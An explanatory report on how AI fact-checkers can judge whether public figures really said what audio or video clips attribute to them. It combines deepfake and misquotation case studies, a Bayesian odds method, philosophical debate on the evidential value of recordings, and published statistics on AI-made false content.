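# How AI Fact-Checkers Should Weigh Audio and Video Evidence of What Public Figures Said

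## What is being asked when someone asks "did they really say that?"

An attribution claim is a claim that a particular person said particular words on some occasion. Newspapers, courts and biographers have long had to judge such claims, and people now also ask AI fact-checkers about them, often attaching an audio or video clip. In this report, the term "AI fact-checker" covers both chatbots and purpose-built systems that use their training, searches or other tools to answer whether a claim is true.

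That clip may be synthetic media, meaning audio, images or video that AI generated in whole or in part. Synthetic media that shows a real person is a deepfake, and AI-generated speech that imitates a real person's voice is a voice clone. Both now cost very little to make, so the obvious question about a suspicious clip is whether AI made it. The answer doesn't settle whether a politician said the words, because a fake clip can repeat a real statement and an untouched clip can seem to show something the politician never said.

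### The parts of an attribution claim

An attribution claim has four parts that can each be wrong on their own: the words, the speaker, the occasion, and the context, meaning whatever came before and after that a listener needs to understand the words.

A September 2026 video of US Vice President JD Vance shows that the parts of this question can have different answers. In it, a figure who looks like Vance and introduces himself by that name tells voters that "things are bad", complains about the price of gas and the war in Iran, and asks for "a second chance". The fact-checking site Lead Stories, in *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026), concluded that AI had generated the video. A TikTok account posted it on 20 September with a label saying so, and a few hours later it appeared on X under a caption about its two million likes. But five days before the TikTok post,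 the All-In podcast had published Vance's appearance at its summit, where he did ask voters to "give us another chance or give us another couple of years", after listing tax cuts and border policy as successes.

Whether Vance really asked for another chance depends on whether the user means the phrase or the speech in the video. He used the phrase at the summit, but nobody ever gave the speech. Its line "things are bad" also conflicts with his summit answer, in which he argued that a lot had gone well. An AI fact-checker that replies only "that video is AI-generated" is correct but leaves the user believing that Vance never made the appeal. Replying "yes, he said that" does more harm, since the user will take it to cover the whole speech.

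A clip can mislead by omitting context even when the words, the speaker and the occasion are all correct. In September 2026 a six-second clip circulated in which Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, says "America deserved 9/11" twice at the United Nations. The footage is real. Lead Stories' *Benjamin Netanyahu Did NOT Say America Deserved 9/11* (2026) used the full address to show that he was quoting the commentator Hassan Piker while attacking New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, for his friendship with Piker. The headline works, even though anyone can hear Netanyahu speak the words, because "say" usually means "assert". Most people who ask whether a politician said something want to know whether the politician meant it. A good answer explains both that he spoke the words and that he was quoting someone he was criticising.

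Some claims come with no recording. In November 2026 a story spread that a live CBS microphone had caught Mamdani vowing to stop the Macy's Thanksgiving parade. Lead Stories' *Mamdani Was NOT Caught On CBS Hot Mic* (2026) traced it to a "comedian" page and found no such audio. Forensic software has nothing to examine in a case like this, but a fact-checker can still check the supposed occasion by finding out whether the named broadcaster has the tape.

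### Two questions, four combinations of answers

"Is this file authentic?" and "did the person say it?" are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers occur. An authentic recording captures a real event, is not generated, and has not been altered in a way that changes what was said.

| | The person said the words | The person did not say the words |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic recording** | Mel Gibson's podcast clip about Los Angeles | An impressionist's own video in the voice of Kamala Harris |
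| **Synthetic or altered recording** | The Republican ad with an AI Chuck Schumer | Old footage of Nigel Farage with new audio |

People misjudged the Gibson clip even though it is an ordinary case. In September 2026 an account impersonating Mel Gibson posted a 56-second video of him attacking California's governor and the mayor of Los Angeles. A community note, one of the user-written corrections on X, called the video AI-generated, but it was genuine. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) traced it to a June 2025 podcast episode, found press coverage from that summer, and ran the footage through six tools, none of which found signs of AI. Two of the six look only for particular companies' hidden watermarks, so their negative results are weak evidence.

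*Viral video of Kamala Harris uses impressionist's audio*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examines a widely shared clip that seemed to show Harris, then US vice president, telling a crowd "Today is today. And yesterday was today yesterday." Harris did not say this. A woman had filmed herself doing an impression, and someone else laid her voice over footage of a speech Harris gave at Howard University in April 2023. The woman's own video is authentic and the voice is human, so software that looks for AI-generated speech would be right to find none.

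In the Schumer ad, by contrast, the words and speaker are right but the scene is invented. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans, released a 30-second video in which an AI version of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeats "Every day gets better for us" and grins. *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (NPR, 2025) reports that Schumer gave that sentence to Punchbowl News for a text-only article about the government shutdown. The ad leaves out the next part of the quotation, where he explained that his party had prepared for a fight over health care. The committee's communications director told NPR, "These are Chuck Schumer's own words." Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the committee could have printed the quotation over a photograph.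 Farid's argument is stronger, because viewers learn from a video how someone said something, and the committee invented that.

Other clips are outright fakes. In May 2026 thousands of people shared a video in which Nigel Farage, leader of the Reform UK party, appears to call London "the wild west" and demand the removal of its mayor. Full Fact's *Video of Nigel Farage altered to include fake audio* (2026) matched the gestures to a December 2025 video about the Budget that mentions neither London nor the mayor. Farage had called the mayor "ghastly" and London "lawless" on other occasions. A forger who wants to be believed will choose words the target might well have said, so sounding in character is weak evidence that a quote is real.

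A single clip can also mix real and invented words. *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, Dale's article for CNN, describes an 85-second ad from March 2026 in which a synthetic version of Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reads out his real old social media posts. Between the posts, the ad adds remarks that there is no evidence he ever made. The NRSC's transcript of its own ad includes "So true, so true" and "Oh I love this one too!" among them. Because no single verdict fits such a clip, an AI fact-checker has to assess each sentence and say separately that the reading itself never took place.

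"Did AI make it?" is an even narrower question than "is it authentic?". *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tests detection software on clips that internet users had flagged as suspicious, and labels a file fake if AI generated or manipulated it. By that definition, a conventionally dubbed video counts as real, and so does a skilled human impersonator's voice. The definition suits the paper's purpose, but a detector can be perfectly accurate by that standard and still pass a clip whose supposed speaker never said any of the words in it.

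### Ways a recording can mislead

- AI generates the whole thing, picture and voice, as in the Vance and Talarico videos.
- Someone puts a cloned or otherwise faked voice over real footage, often adjusting the lips to match. Besides the Farage clip, Soch Fact Check found manipulated audio on an interview with the Indian politician Shashi Tharoor, in which he seemed to discuss a war that had not begun when he sat for it.
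- An editor cuts or splices a real recording so that it carries a different meaning.
- A human impersonator supplies the voice.
- The recording is authentic and the caption, date, place or transcript is false, or the clip stops too early or starts too late.

Splicing doesn't require AI, and respectable organisations do it. In 2024 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast a documentary containing an edited passage from Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021. *BBC apologizes to Trump over documentary edit* (Sexton, 2025) reported that the programme joined excerpts more than 50 minutes apart and dropped a section in which Trump said he wanted supporters to demonstrate peacefully. PBS found that the edit combined three quotations from two sections of the speech into one. Trump spoke every word that viewers heard, but not as the continuous passage they seemed to be hearing. The BBC apologised,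 saying the edit "unintentionally created the impression" of one continuous section, but denies that it defamed him. In November 2026 a federal judge let Trump's defamation claim go forward without ruling on its merits (Associated Press, 2026, *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed*).

Fact-checkers who publish on the web have a standard set of codes for these cases, *MediaManipulationRatingEnumeration*, which is part of the shared vocabulary schema.org. Its six codes are original, missing context, edited or cropped, transformed, staged, and satire or parody. They group cases differently from the list above, since "transformed" covers deepfakes, sound-alike voices and old-fashioned dubbing. Codes can also overlap. The Netanyahu clip, for example, is both "original" and "missing context". A parody reshared without its original setting will usually move from "satire" to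 "missing context", so the right code depends on how the user came across the file.

A fact-checker can often reject a clip without knowing how it was made, and few users need to know. Full Fact reported in *Audio clip of Joe Biden saying he 'removed Imran Khan from power'* that experts disagreed about the method. Analysts convened by the human rights group WITNESS thought the audio had more likely been spliced, given its poor grammar and unnatural cadence, while a model trained by Farid's team classified it as AI-generated. Full Fact still judged that the clip was not real.

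### What an AI fact-checker does with the question

The system identifies the claim, examines the file if there is one and the system is able to, searches for other evidence, weighs what it has found, and answers. Published systems differ mostly in how much of the file's content they keep after the early steps.

*RW-Post* (2026) describes a pipeline for posts with images, in which five language-model agents separately handle planning, text retrieval, image analysis, reasoning, and writing the explanation. The image agent compares the picture with other copies online to look for tampering, compares the caption with the web pages it retrieves, and runs a deepfake detector. The reasoning agent receives these results as auxiliary evidence, alongside the text. Treating them as auxiliary is about right, given how detectors perform outside the laboratory, which a later section covers.

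*Turkish Multimodal Video Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a video system that uses much less of the information in its file. It transcribes the audio with speech recognition software, converts the picture to text, and does not use the video itself after that. The text is enough to catch authentic footage with a false location attached, one of the paper's examples, but not to identify who is speaking. A transcript of the impressionist's riddle would read the same if Harris had spoken it. The system also gives a binary verdict, so it cannot return "unresolved" when the evidence supports neither "said it" nor "did not say it".

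The agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) has one tool for web search, two for scholarly search and one for running code, and can use them for up to eight rounds. It returns a verdict with a stated confidence and, optionally, its sources. None of the tools opens a video. For many attribution claims this matters less than it might seem, because finding the full speech on the web settles more cases than examining the clip.

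A chatbot without tools cannot search. If it accepts only text, it cannot examine the file either, and if it accepts sound or pictures, it still has no original to compare them with. It can identify the claim, split it into parts, weigh what its training data contained, and answer. That may be enough for a famous old misquotation, but not for last week's clip. Training data that ended in August 2026, for example, includes neither Vance's summit appearance nor the fake that followed it. In such cases the chatbot should say that it cannot check and name the record that would settle the matter.

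### The rule for weighing evidence

Weighing needs a rule, and the standard one is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 4 mean one true case for every four false ones, a probability of 20%. The prior odds are the odds, before considering the evidence, that the person said the words. They come largely from the base rate, which is how often claims of this kind turn out to be fabricated. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person said the words than if they did not. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however striking the evidence looks. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds.

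In an invented example, a user asks about a quotation from a mayor, and the prior odds that such a quotation is genuine, based on past experience, are 1 to 4. A local news account has posted the same words. News accounts sometimes repeat rumours, so suppose such a post is only three times as likely if the mayor said the words as if the mayor did not. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3 / (3 + 4), or about 43%.

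Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such quotations, 20 are real and 80 are false. If a supporting post turns up for 60% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones, 12 real and 16 false quotations have one. So 12 of the 28 quotations with a post, or 43%, are real. The post triples the odds that a quotation is real, but the quotation is still more likely false than real.

Both numbers in the formula concern whether the mayor said the words, not whether a file is authentic. If the user also has a video of the mayor speaking that is certainly synthetic, the odds do not fall to zero. If the mayor was supposed to have made the remark to a newspaper, with no camera present, anyone who wanted a video would have had to synthesise it whether the quotation was real or not, so the likelihood ratio might be 0.8. Starting again from 1 to 4, the odds become 1 to 5, about 17%. If the mayor was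 supposed to have made the remark at a televised meeting, there would be real footage of a genuine remark, and hardly anyone would bother to fake it. The ratio might then be 0.05, making the odds 1 to 80, a little over 1%.

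## What a recording proves once fakes are cheap

For most of the twentieth century, nobody had to estimate a likelihood ratio for a tape of a politician, because the ratio was obviously huge. Faking a convincing recording took a gifted mimic or a film studio, so a tape that turned up was almost certainly real. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, by the philosopher Regina Rini (2020), describes how a tape disproved Richard Nixon's denials. For months he denied having known of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him. Then he handed over a June 1972 recording from his own secret system in the Oval Office, on which he orders the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone. After she released the audio, he said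 he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, since he hears it only "through my own body". He soon had to resign.

Both tapes outweighed the denial because such a tape was very unlikely to exist if the man had never said the words. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), people trust video and audio partly because they take much more time and money to fake than a sketch or a spoken claim. Once forgery becomes quick and cheap, that reason for trust weakens, and the odds formula shows by how much.

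### What cheap forgery does to the likelihood ratio

Suppose a clip appears online in which a government minister seems to make a damaging remark on a private call. Before the clip appeared, the odds that the minister had made the remark were 1 to 99. Most private remarks never get out, so assume that a real recording surfaces 2% of the time when the minister did make the remark. Assume also that forgery is expensive, and that a convincing fake surfaces 0.01% of the time when the minister did not. The clip is then 2% / 0.01% = 200 times as probable if the minister made the remark as if not. The odds become 200 to 99, a probability of about 67%.

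If voice cloning becomes so cheap that a forgery surfaces 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio drops to 2, the odds become 2 to 99, and the probability is about 2%. The probability falls this far even if the recording is identical.

Out of a million such cases, the minister really made the remark in 10,000, and 200 of those produce a tape. In the other 990,000, forgers produce 99 tapes at the old rate or 9,900 at the new one. The share of tapes that are real therefore drops from 200 in 299 to 200 in 10,100.

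| How often a forgery of an unspoken remark surfaces | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the minister said it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 2,000 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 200 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 17% |
| 1% | 2 | 2% |
| 2% | 1 | 1% |

In the last row, the tape is not evidence of what the minister said. The prior matters too. If the odds had started at 1 to 4, perhaps because the minister often talks this way, the probability that the minister said it would be 98% with the expensive-forgery tape and 33% with the cheap-forgery tape.

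The example's assumptions can easily fail. Its 1% forgery rate is high for one remark by one person. Software makes the file easy to produce, but somebody still has to want to fake this remark by this minister, and then has to get the clip into circulation. For a head of government and a remark that rumour already attributes to them, 1% might be too low. For a deputy mayor in a small town it is probably far too high, and the ratio from before fakes were easy to make may still apply.

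The example also holds the 2% fixed, but phones have made real recordings easier to make. If real tapes and forgeries both became ten times as common, the ratio would not change. The example assumes that forgers fake only remarks that nobody made. If they are just as likely to fake one that the minister did make, the chance of a tape given a true remark is about 3%, and the ratio rises from 2 to 3. Finally, the clip is the only evidence in the example, with no known source and no technical examination.

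A speech that millions watched live differs from this example because we would expect dozens of recordings, rather than a 2% chance of one. Suppose broadcasters' archives would contain the words 99% of the time if the minister spoke them on air, and 0.01% of the time if not. Finding them there gives a likelihood ratio of 9,900, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 100 to 1. Not finding them is also strong evidence that the minister didn't say them on air. For a private call, the lack of a second recording means very little, since most real calls leave none.

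### Fallis on the information that a video carries

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, developed the idea behind this arithmetic into a general argument in 2021. *Real Fakes* (Harris 2022) explains it with an analogy to snakes. The venomous coral snake has a pattern that warns predators off, and some harmless king snakes have nearly the same one. How strongly the pattern is evidence of venom depends on how probable it is on a venomous snake compared with a harmless one, so each additional harmless mimic makes it weaker evidence.

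A signal carries information about an event to the extent that it is more likely when the event happened than when it didn't. A video of a politician making a gaffe used to be very unlikely to exist unless the politician had made the gaffe. Deepfakes make such a video more likely to exist even when there was no gaffe, so videos now carry less information, and people can learn less from watching them.

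Recordings carry less information when fakes are cheap, but still some, and how much depends on the probabilities. Fallis borrows his measure of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, as Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) point out in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*. Skyrms measures the information in favour of a claim as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its probability after the signal to its probability before. When forgery is expensive, the minister's tape raises the probability from 1% to 67%, so it carries about 6 bits. When forgery is cheap, it carries about 1 bit.

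Fallis's conclusion is about videos as a class, but the measure works just as well on narrower classes, and the results differ between them. An unsourced recording of a phone call loses most of its information, since a forger only has to supply a voice. A broadcaster's own archive copy of a speech loses hardly any, because cheap software doesn't make it much easier to put a fake into that archive. A clip of the same speech on an anonymous account falls somewhere between the two, and the user who asks about it usually has only the clip.

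### Rini on recordings as a backstop for testimony

Rini worries less about people believing fakes than about what happens to ordinary conversation once nobody trusts recordings.

1. Most of what people know about public events comes from testimony, meaning what other people tell them.
2. Relying on testimony is reasonable largely because speakers who lie or talk nonsense lose their reputations.
3. Recordings help to enforce this. Sometimes a tape exposes a false account, which she calls acute correction. More often people speak carefully because somebody might be recording, which she calls passive regulation and thinks more important.
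4. Recordings can do this because people treat them as a kind of perception, closer to seeing an event than to hearing about it, and so let them overrule testimony.
5. Public rows about possible deepfakes, which she calls backstop crises, will teach people to treat a recording as just another person's word.
6. A recording with only that status can't overrule testimony, so speakers lose a reason to be honest.

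For the fourth step she draws on work about photographs. She had visited a temple in Sicily and thought a painting of it looked wrong, but she couldn't say why. A photograph immediately showed that the painter had chosen an impossible viewpoint. People let a photograph correct a painting because a painter's choices affect the picture far more than a photographer's do.

The fifth step is a prediction, which Rini admits is speculative. She imagines an audio recording, leaked late in a presidential campaign, in which a candidate seems to collude with a foreign intelligence service. Even with strong prior reasons to suspect the candidate, she would seriously doubt the tape, since many people would have a motive to fake it. That is the right reaction to an unsourced recording. But she need not disbelieve the story, because her prior reasons for suspicion remain even if the tape adds little to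 them.

In her broadcast example, a politician joins a television programme by video link and says something offensive, and the politician's staff then claim that an impostor using real-time deepfake software took the call. The live broadcast proves little here, because the broadcaster saw only the video feed. A broadcast speech in a full hall is much harder to explain away, because hundreds of people saw the speaker in person and several cameras recorded it. A fact-checker should ask about witnesses and cameras before giving much weight to a broadcast being live.

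Rini gives four reasons to worry more about fake recordings than about doctored photographs, which people have known about for a century without testimony collapsing. First, moving, talking recordings grip people more than stills do. Second, machine learning lets a forger answer a challenge quickly. When Donald Trump's 2016 campaign insisted that no camera had caught its manager grabbing a reporter's arm, reporters found two videos from different angles, which convinced people partly because nobody could then have faked two videos overnight. Third, fakes can now appear in bulk, as false news stories do. Fourth, people used video to check doubtful photographs, but they have nothing comparable for checking video.

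A second recording used to settle a dispute over who said what because a forger couldn't make one in time, but a forger can now fake a phone call quickly enough. Rini's larger prediction, made in 2020, was that people might have little reason to trust strangers' testimony within a few years, and it has held up less well. Something like her backstop crisis has certainly happened on a small scale, as with the false alarm over Mel Gibson's podcast clip. But that clip came from an original episode, and Rini's argument would apply fully only to a clip with no original.

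### Matthews on authentic videos with fakes nearby

Suppose a user watches an authentic clip of a politician on a site full of fakes that would have fooled the same user, and correctly believes that the politician said the words. Does the user know that the politician said them?

Philosophers have long debated a similar case. Henry drives through countryside where somebody has put up barn façades, and he happens to look at the one real barn. He sees well and correctly believes he is looking at a barn, but many philosophers deny that he knows it, because he could so easily have looked at a façade. In *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, Matthews (2023) describes a digital version in which a hacker adds fake tumours to most of a batch of lung scans. A radiologist called Derek happens to open a genuine scan and correctly reports no tumour. Matthews thinks Derek also lacks knowledge,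 even though his report is correct.

The next step depends on the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's view that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it comes from the person's cognitive ability and the same basis would not lead to a false belief in any close possible world. A possible world is a way things could have gone, and it is close if it differs little from what actually happened. An improbable world can be close. For example, a losing lottery ticket had almost no chance of winning, but it would have won if a few balls had fallen differently.

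Matthews then reduces the fakes in Derek's batch to one. Opening the wrong scan is now improbable, but it would still take only a small change in circumstances, so on Pritchard's condition Derek still lacks knowledge. The internet is a lot like a batch with one good fake in it. If Derek lacks knowledge, then people don't know things from online videos either, even when the videos are authentic and their beliefs are true.

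Matthews treats this result as a problem for Pritchard's condition, because people depend on video for much of what they know. On John Greco's rival account, a person's ability need only produce true beliefs "almost always" in the surrounding conditions, so Derek can still have knowledge if there is one fake, but not if the batch is full of them. Harris is stricter than Greco in one respect, arguing that fakes can threaten knowledge before anyone has made one, if the environment is the kind in which they probably exist.

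Greco's account is easier to use for a system that reports a probability. If one clip in 10,000 from some channel is a fake, a belief based on a clip from that channel will be right 99.99% of the time, whether or not the one fake was "close". Pritchard's condition is more useful as a warning about flat assertions, because an AI fact-checker that replies "yes, that's real" after looking only at the clip may be right by luck.

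On either account, the unsourced call is weak evidence where forged calls are common, even if this one is authentic. The strength of the broadcast speech as evidence depends on where a viewer saw it. Someone who watched JD Vance's summit appearance on the podcast's own channel could not easily have seen the AI-generated version there, but someone who came across the "another chance" line while scrolling could have seen either version.

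Matthews considers an obvious defence of Pritchard, that people notice where videos come from and ignore the dubious ones. Matthews replies by citing the experiment behind Derek's case, in which radiologists missed 90% of the faked tumours, and 60% even after the researchers warned them. These results show that experts often can't spot fakes by looking, but they show little about whether people can judge sources, which was the point of the defence. A better reply is that the hacker got the fakes into the hospital's own system, which the radiologist had good reason to trust.

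### The case that trust never rested on the pixels

In *Video on demand* (2021), Keith Raymond Harris argues that fears of a catastrophe are overblown, because a video's evidential power depends on its source as well as its content. Viewers may doubt the most realistic footage from a dubious source and accept poor footage from one they trust, and better fakes don't change this. Harris later compared video with testimony in the magazine *Psyche*, in a passage reprinted in Mind Matters' *Philosopher: Deepfakes less of a threat than feared*. On this view, footage broadcast by a reputable news organisation is powerful evidence, while footage from an anonymous account is limited evidence however real it looks.

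In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that deepfakes look much less alarming once philosophers recognize that recordings belong to a social practice with norms. On this view, trust in a recording has always included trust in the people who film, cut, caption and share it, and a new tool for breaking the norms doesn't change them or the penalties for breaking them. He also argues that the long history of manipulated photographs undercuts the claim that deepfakes are new, and that proposed remedies rely too heavily on technology.

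Rini supplies some of the history. Stalin's retouchers removed comrades who had fallen from favor from successive versions of a 1926 group photograph until he stood alone. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle published photographs of fairies that two girls had taken in Yorkshire. Kodak's technicians declined to certify them but found no signs of faking, and in a sense there were none, because the girls had photographed cardboard cut-outs. Conan Doyle then relied on one girl's "frank nature". The case is an awkward precedent for both technical examination and trust in the source, since neither exposed the trick.

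Atencia-Linares and Artiga reply to Fallis using his own example of snake mimicry. They point out that mimics are common in nature, yet warning signals survive because other things keep them reliable. Some signals are hard to fake. Funnel-web spiders signal their weight by shaking the web, and a light spider can't shake it like a heavy one unless a researcher glues on a weight. Other signals take more effort to fake than to send honestly, or animals punish the cheats. Mimics also need the signal to keep working, since predators that stopped heeding the pattern would eat the king snakes too. The two philosophers concede that some of these safeguards may be weakening for video, but they think video will stay reliable overall.

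That may be true of video overall, but it is little help in judging a single clip. A forger who wants to swing an election next week gains nothing by preserving the credibility of video for next year. Punishment deters only people who can be found, which leaves out anonymous uploaders. The point about the consequences of each kind of error applies better to a single clip. Pollinators will keep visiting flowers even when most are fakes, provided that a wasted visit does them little harm and missing a real flower does them a lot. A fact-checker faces the opposite balance, because wrongly telling thousands of people that a named person said something vile is a serious error.

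Sorell (2022) adds in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that technical quality isn't the main thing that makes visual misinformation believable. If so, near-perfect fakes should matter less than many people fear. They would still matter to a careful fact-checker, who could rule out fakes when they were crude and now can't.

The historical argument is incomplete, because the fact that someone could always fake a recording shows only that the forgery rate was never zero. The likelihood ratio depends on how high that rate is, and the rate is very different when anybody with a laptop can clone a voice than when only a few studios and regimes like Stalin's could make fakes. Habgood-Coote and Harris make a much stronger argument about sources, and Rini's best examples support it. Nixon's tape came from his own recording system and he surrendered it himself, so hardly anyone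 needed to wonder who had made it. Fukuda's came from the reporter who was in the room, so its source was also known.

The view that a recording's value as evidence comes from its sources gives clear answers in both test cases. On this view, a fact-checker should believe the broadcast speech because broadcasters and the people who were there vouch for it. In *Deepfakes, Public Announcements, and Political Mobilization*, Hyska (2026) calls recordings like this videographic public announcements, which a large public sees while knowing that everyone else can see them too. Hyska studies how they mobilise people, a question left aside in the debate about what each viewer learns. The same publicity also protects against false attributions, since people who watched the speech will quickly correct anyone who misquotes it.

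On the source view, the leaked call's value as evidence depends almost entirely on who vouches for it. Suppose forgeries still surface 1% of the time, as in the minister example, but this recording reached a newspaper that publishes only after establishing who made it and how it got out. Suppose also that a true remark gets into print this way 1% of the time, and that a forgery of a remark the minister never made gets past the checks 0.005% of the time. The ratio is 200 again and the probability is back at 67%, although forging a call is as easy as ever. If the newspaper checked only that the voice sounded right, nearly every good forgery would pass, and the ratio would fall back towards 2.

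## How often quotes and clips of public figures turn out to be fabricated

The minister example used invented forgery rates, and an AI fact-checker judging a real clip needs real ones. Several organisations publish related figures, but none is the base rate used in the odds formula. They give AI's share of the false stories that fact-checkers or social media users have caught, which ranges from 5% to 32% depending on the source.

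### What the published counts measure

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body, collects monthly figures from a network of fact-checking organisations. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) counts 1,525 articles from 35 organisations in September 2026, of which 235 (15%) dealt with false stories created or manipulated with AI. The share varies considerably from month to month. It was 14% in November 2025 (EDMO, 2025) and 16% in December (EDMO, 2026). It reached 20% in January 2026, and EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026) links the rise to a run of crises that set off waves of AI footage. A system still using January's figure in September would have overestimated the share by a third.

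The share also varies between countries. The Italian Digital Media Observatory's *Le proteste in Francia e in Italia alimentano la disinformazione xenofoba* (2026) puts the EU average for October 2026 at 18% and the Italian share at 31.6% (42 of 133 articles). With 133 articles, chance could shift the Italian share by about eight percentage points either way, which isn't enough to explain the gap. But only three Italian publishers contributed, so the gap may reflect what they chose to cover.

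EDMO counts articles, so a video that five members debunk adds five to the total. Few of the AI stories in these reports are about something a person said. Italy's October examples include looted shops, Paris in flames and the Pink Panther at a French protest. The September report also lists several false claims about politicians' statements, but does not link them to AI. One claims that Angela Merkel admitted allowing uncontrolled migration to curb the rise of the far-right AfD. Another claims that the Portuguese Socialist leader José Luís Carneiro argued that Portugal should take in the migrants who entered Ceuta.

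Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. The share is higher in ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), a worldwide tally by Henk van Ess, who trains journalists in verification. It covers 3,876 claims that fact-checkers reviewed between January and May 2026, and lists 1,229 of them (32%) as involving AI. The largest type is "fabricated text claim", with 948 claims (24% of the total).

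Two parts of the method probably inflate the AI share. Van Ess's software searches Google's index of fact-checks for more than 65 terms, including "deepfake", which favors AI fakes. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then sorts the claims into categories. The report gives no error rate for this step, only a warning that the model may misplace edge cases, and some of the labels look doubtful. The 1,229 "AI-involved" claims include 114 fabricated screenshots, 46 collages and 40 altered text labels, all of which can be made without AI. Without those 200 claims, the share drops to 27%.

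An earlier edition from ImageWhisperer had 2,189 claims, of which 31% involved AI and 26% were fabricated text. The main shares held steady while the sample grew by three quarters, though any errors from the search terms or the labelling model would affect both editions. AI probably plays a part in roughly a quarter to a third of the claims in this index. The finer categories are good only for rough comparisons.

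The Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa analysed 1,294 fact-checks of AI content in at least ten languages. Ferreira (2026), in *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns*, reports that the yearly number of these fact-checks rose from 160 in 2023 to 578 in 2025, with another 205 by March 2026. The set includes only fact-checks of AI content, so it can't be used to estimate what share of content is AI-made. The growth could come from more fakes, more fact-checkers looking for them, or more publishers adding their work to Google's index.

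Lupa used that index too, so its study can't independently confirm van Ess's tally. Van Ess counted 844 AI-involved claims for January to March 2026, about four times Lupa's 205. Even if Lupa stopped counting at the end of February, van Ess had 530 by then. The gap presumably comes from different search terms and different ideas of what counts as AI.

The lowest share comes from Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*. They studied 91,452 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025, each with a community note that users with differing perspectives had rated helpful. GPT-4-turbo classed 4,577 of the posts, or 5%, as AI-generated.

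Unlike van Ess, they report a check on the labels. Three research assistants each reviewed 400 posts. On average, the assistants judged that 75% of the posts the model had labeled AI-generated were AI-generated, as were 22% of the posts it had labeled "not AI". The paper treats this as support for the labels, but the result is much less reassuring for the whole dataset, because nearly all the posts are in the "not AI" group. If the assistants were right, 75% of the 4,577 posts labeled AI-generated and 22% of the other 86,875 would be AI-generated, which is about 22,500 posts, or 25% of the total.

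The assistants often disagreed with one another, so the 25% figure isn't trustworthy either. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.32, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Still, the 5% figure could easily be several times too low.

### Written quotations compared with audio and video

ImageWhisperer comes closest to counting false quotations. It has 76 claims under "misattributed quote" and 136 under "deepfake video", but the model could just as well have put invented quotations under "fabricated text claim" (948 claims) or "fake screenshot" (111). If more than about 1 in 16 of the fabricated text claims are invented quotations, false quotations outnumber deepfake videos. That seems likely, since political figures are the subject of 1,622 of the 3,876 claims.

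Fake videos of public figures speaking could still outnumber fabricated written quotations, because some of the 322 claims under "AI-generated video" must show public figures speaking. If all of them did, about 40% of the fabricated text claims would have to be quotations for the written fakes to outnumber the videos. The list of types has no entry for audio, so it is unclear where a fake phone call would be counted.

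A large number of fake written quotations doesn't mean that written quotations are usually fake, because newspapers print thousands of real ones every day and hardly anyone asks a fact-checker about them. But with so many fakes, the lack of a clip is no reason to trust a quotation. It has always been easy to invent a sentence and attribute it to someone, so AI has changed the odds that a written quotation is fake much less than the odds that a voice recording is.

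Misleading footage is more often real but out of context than fabricated. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports that Full Fact found misleading use of genuine information to be more common than outright fabrication. Van Ess's tally has 1,124 claims about old or out-of-context media, against 880 for AI-generated images, AI-generated videos and deepfakes together. Many of these show wars and protests instead of politicians talking, but an AI fact-checker that looks only for signs of synthesis will miss a lot of misleading clips.

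### Why the share among checked items is not the share among all clips

Nearly everything in these counts is false. Cristina Tardáguila, Lupa's founder, told Ferreira that the "vast majority" of what fact-checkers analyse ends up with a false or misleading label. EDMO's 18% is therefore the share of false stories that AI helped to make, and a user can't infer from it how likely a particular clip is to be false.

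Counting both the real and fake clips that fact-checkers examined would also give a misleading figure, because fact-checkers sensibly choose clips that look wrong. Suppose a million clips of politicians speaking circulate in a month, and 1% of them are fabricated. Fact-checkers write up 1 in 20 of the fakes and 1 in 2,000 of the authentic clips.

| | All clips | Clips that fact-checkers write up |
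|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 10,000 | 500 |
| Authentic | 990,000 | 495 |
| Share fabricated | 1% | 50% |

The fact-checkers made no mistakes here, but their published record would suggest that about half of all clips are fake. Selection multiplies the odds of fabrication by the rate at which fake clips get articles divided by the rate for authentic clips. A fake is 100 times as likely as an authentic clip to get an article, so odds of 1 to 99 become 100 to 99.

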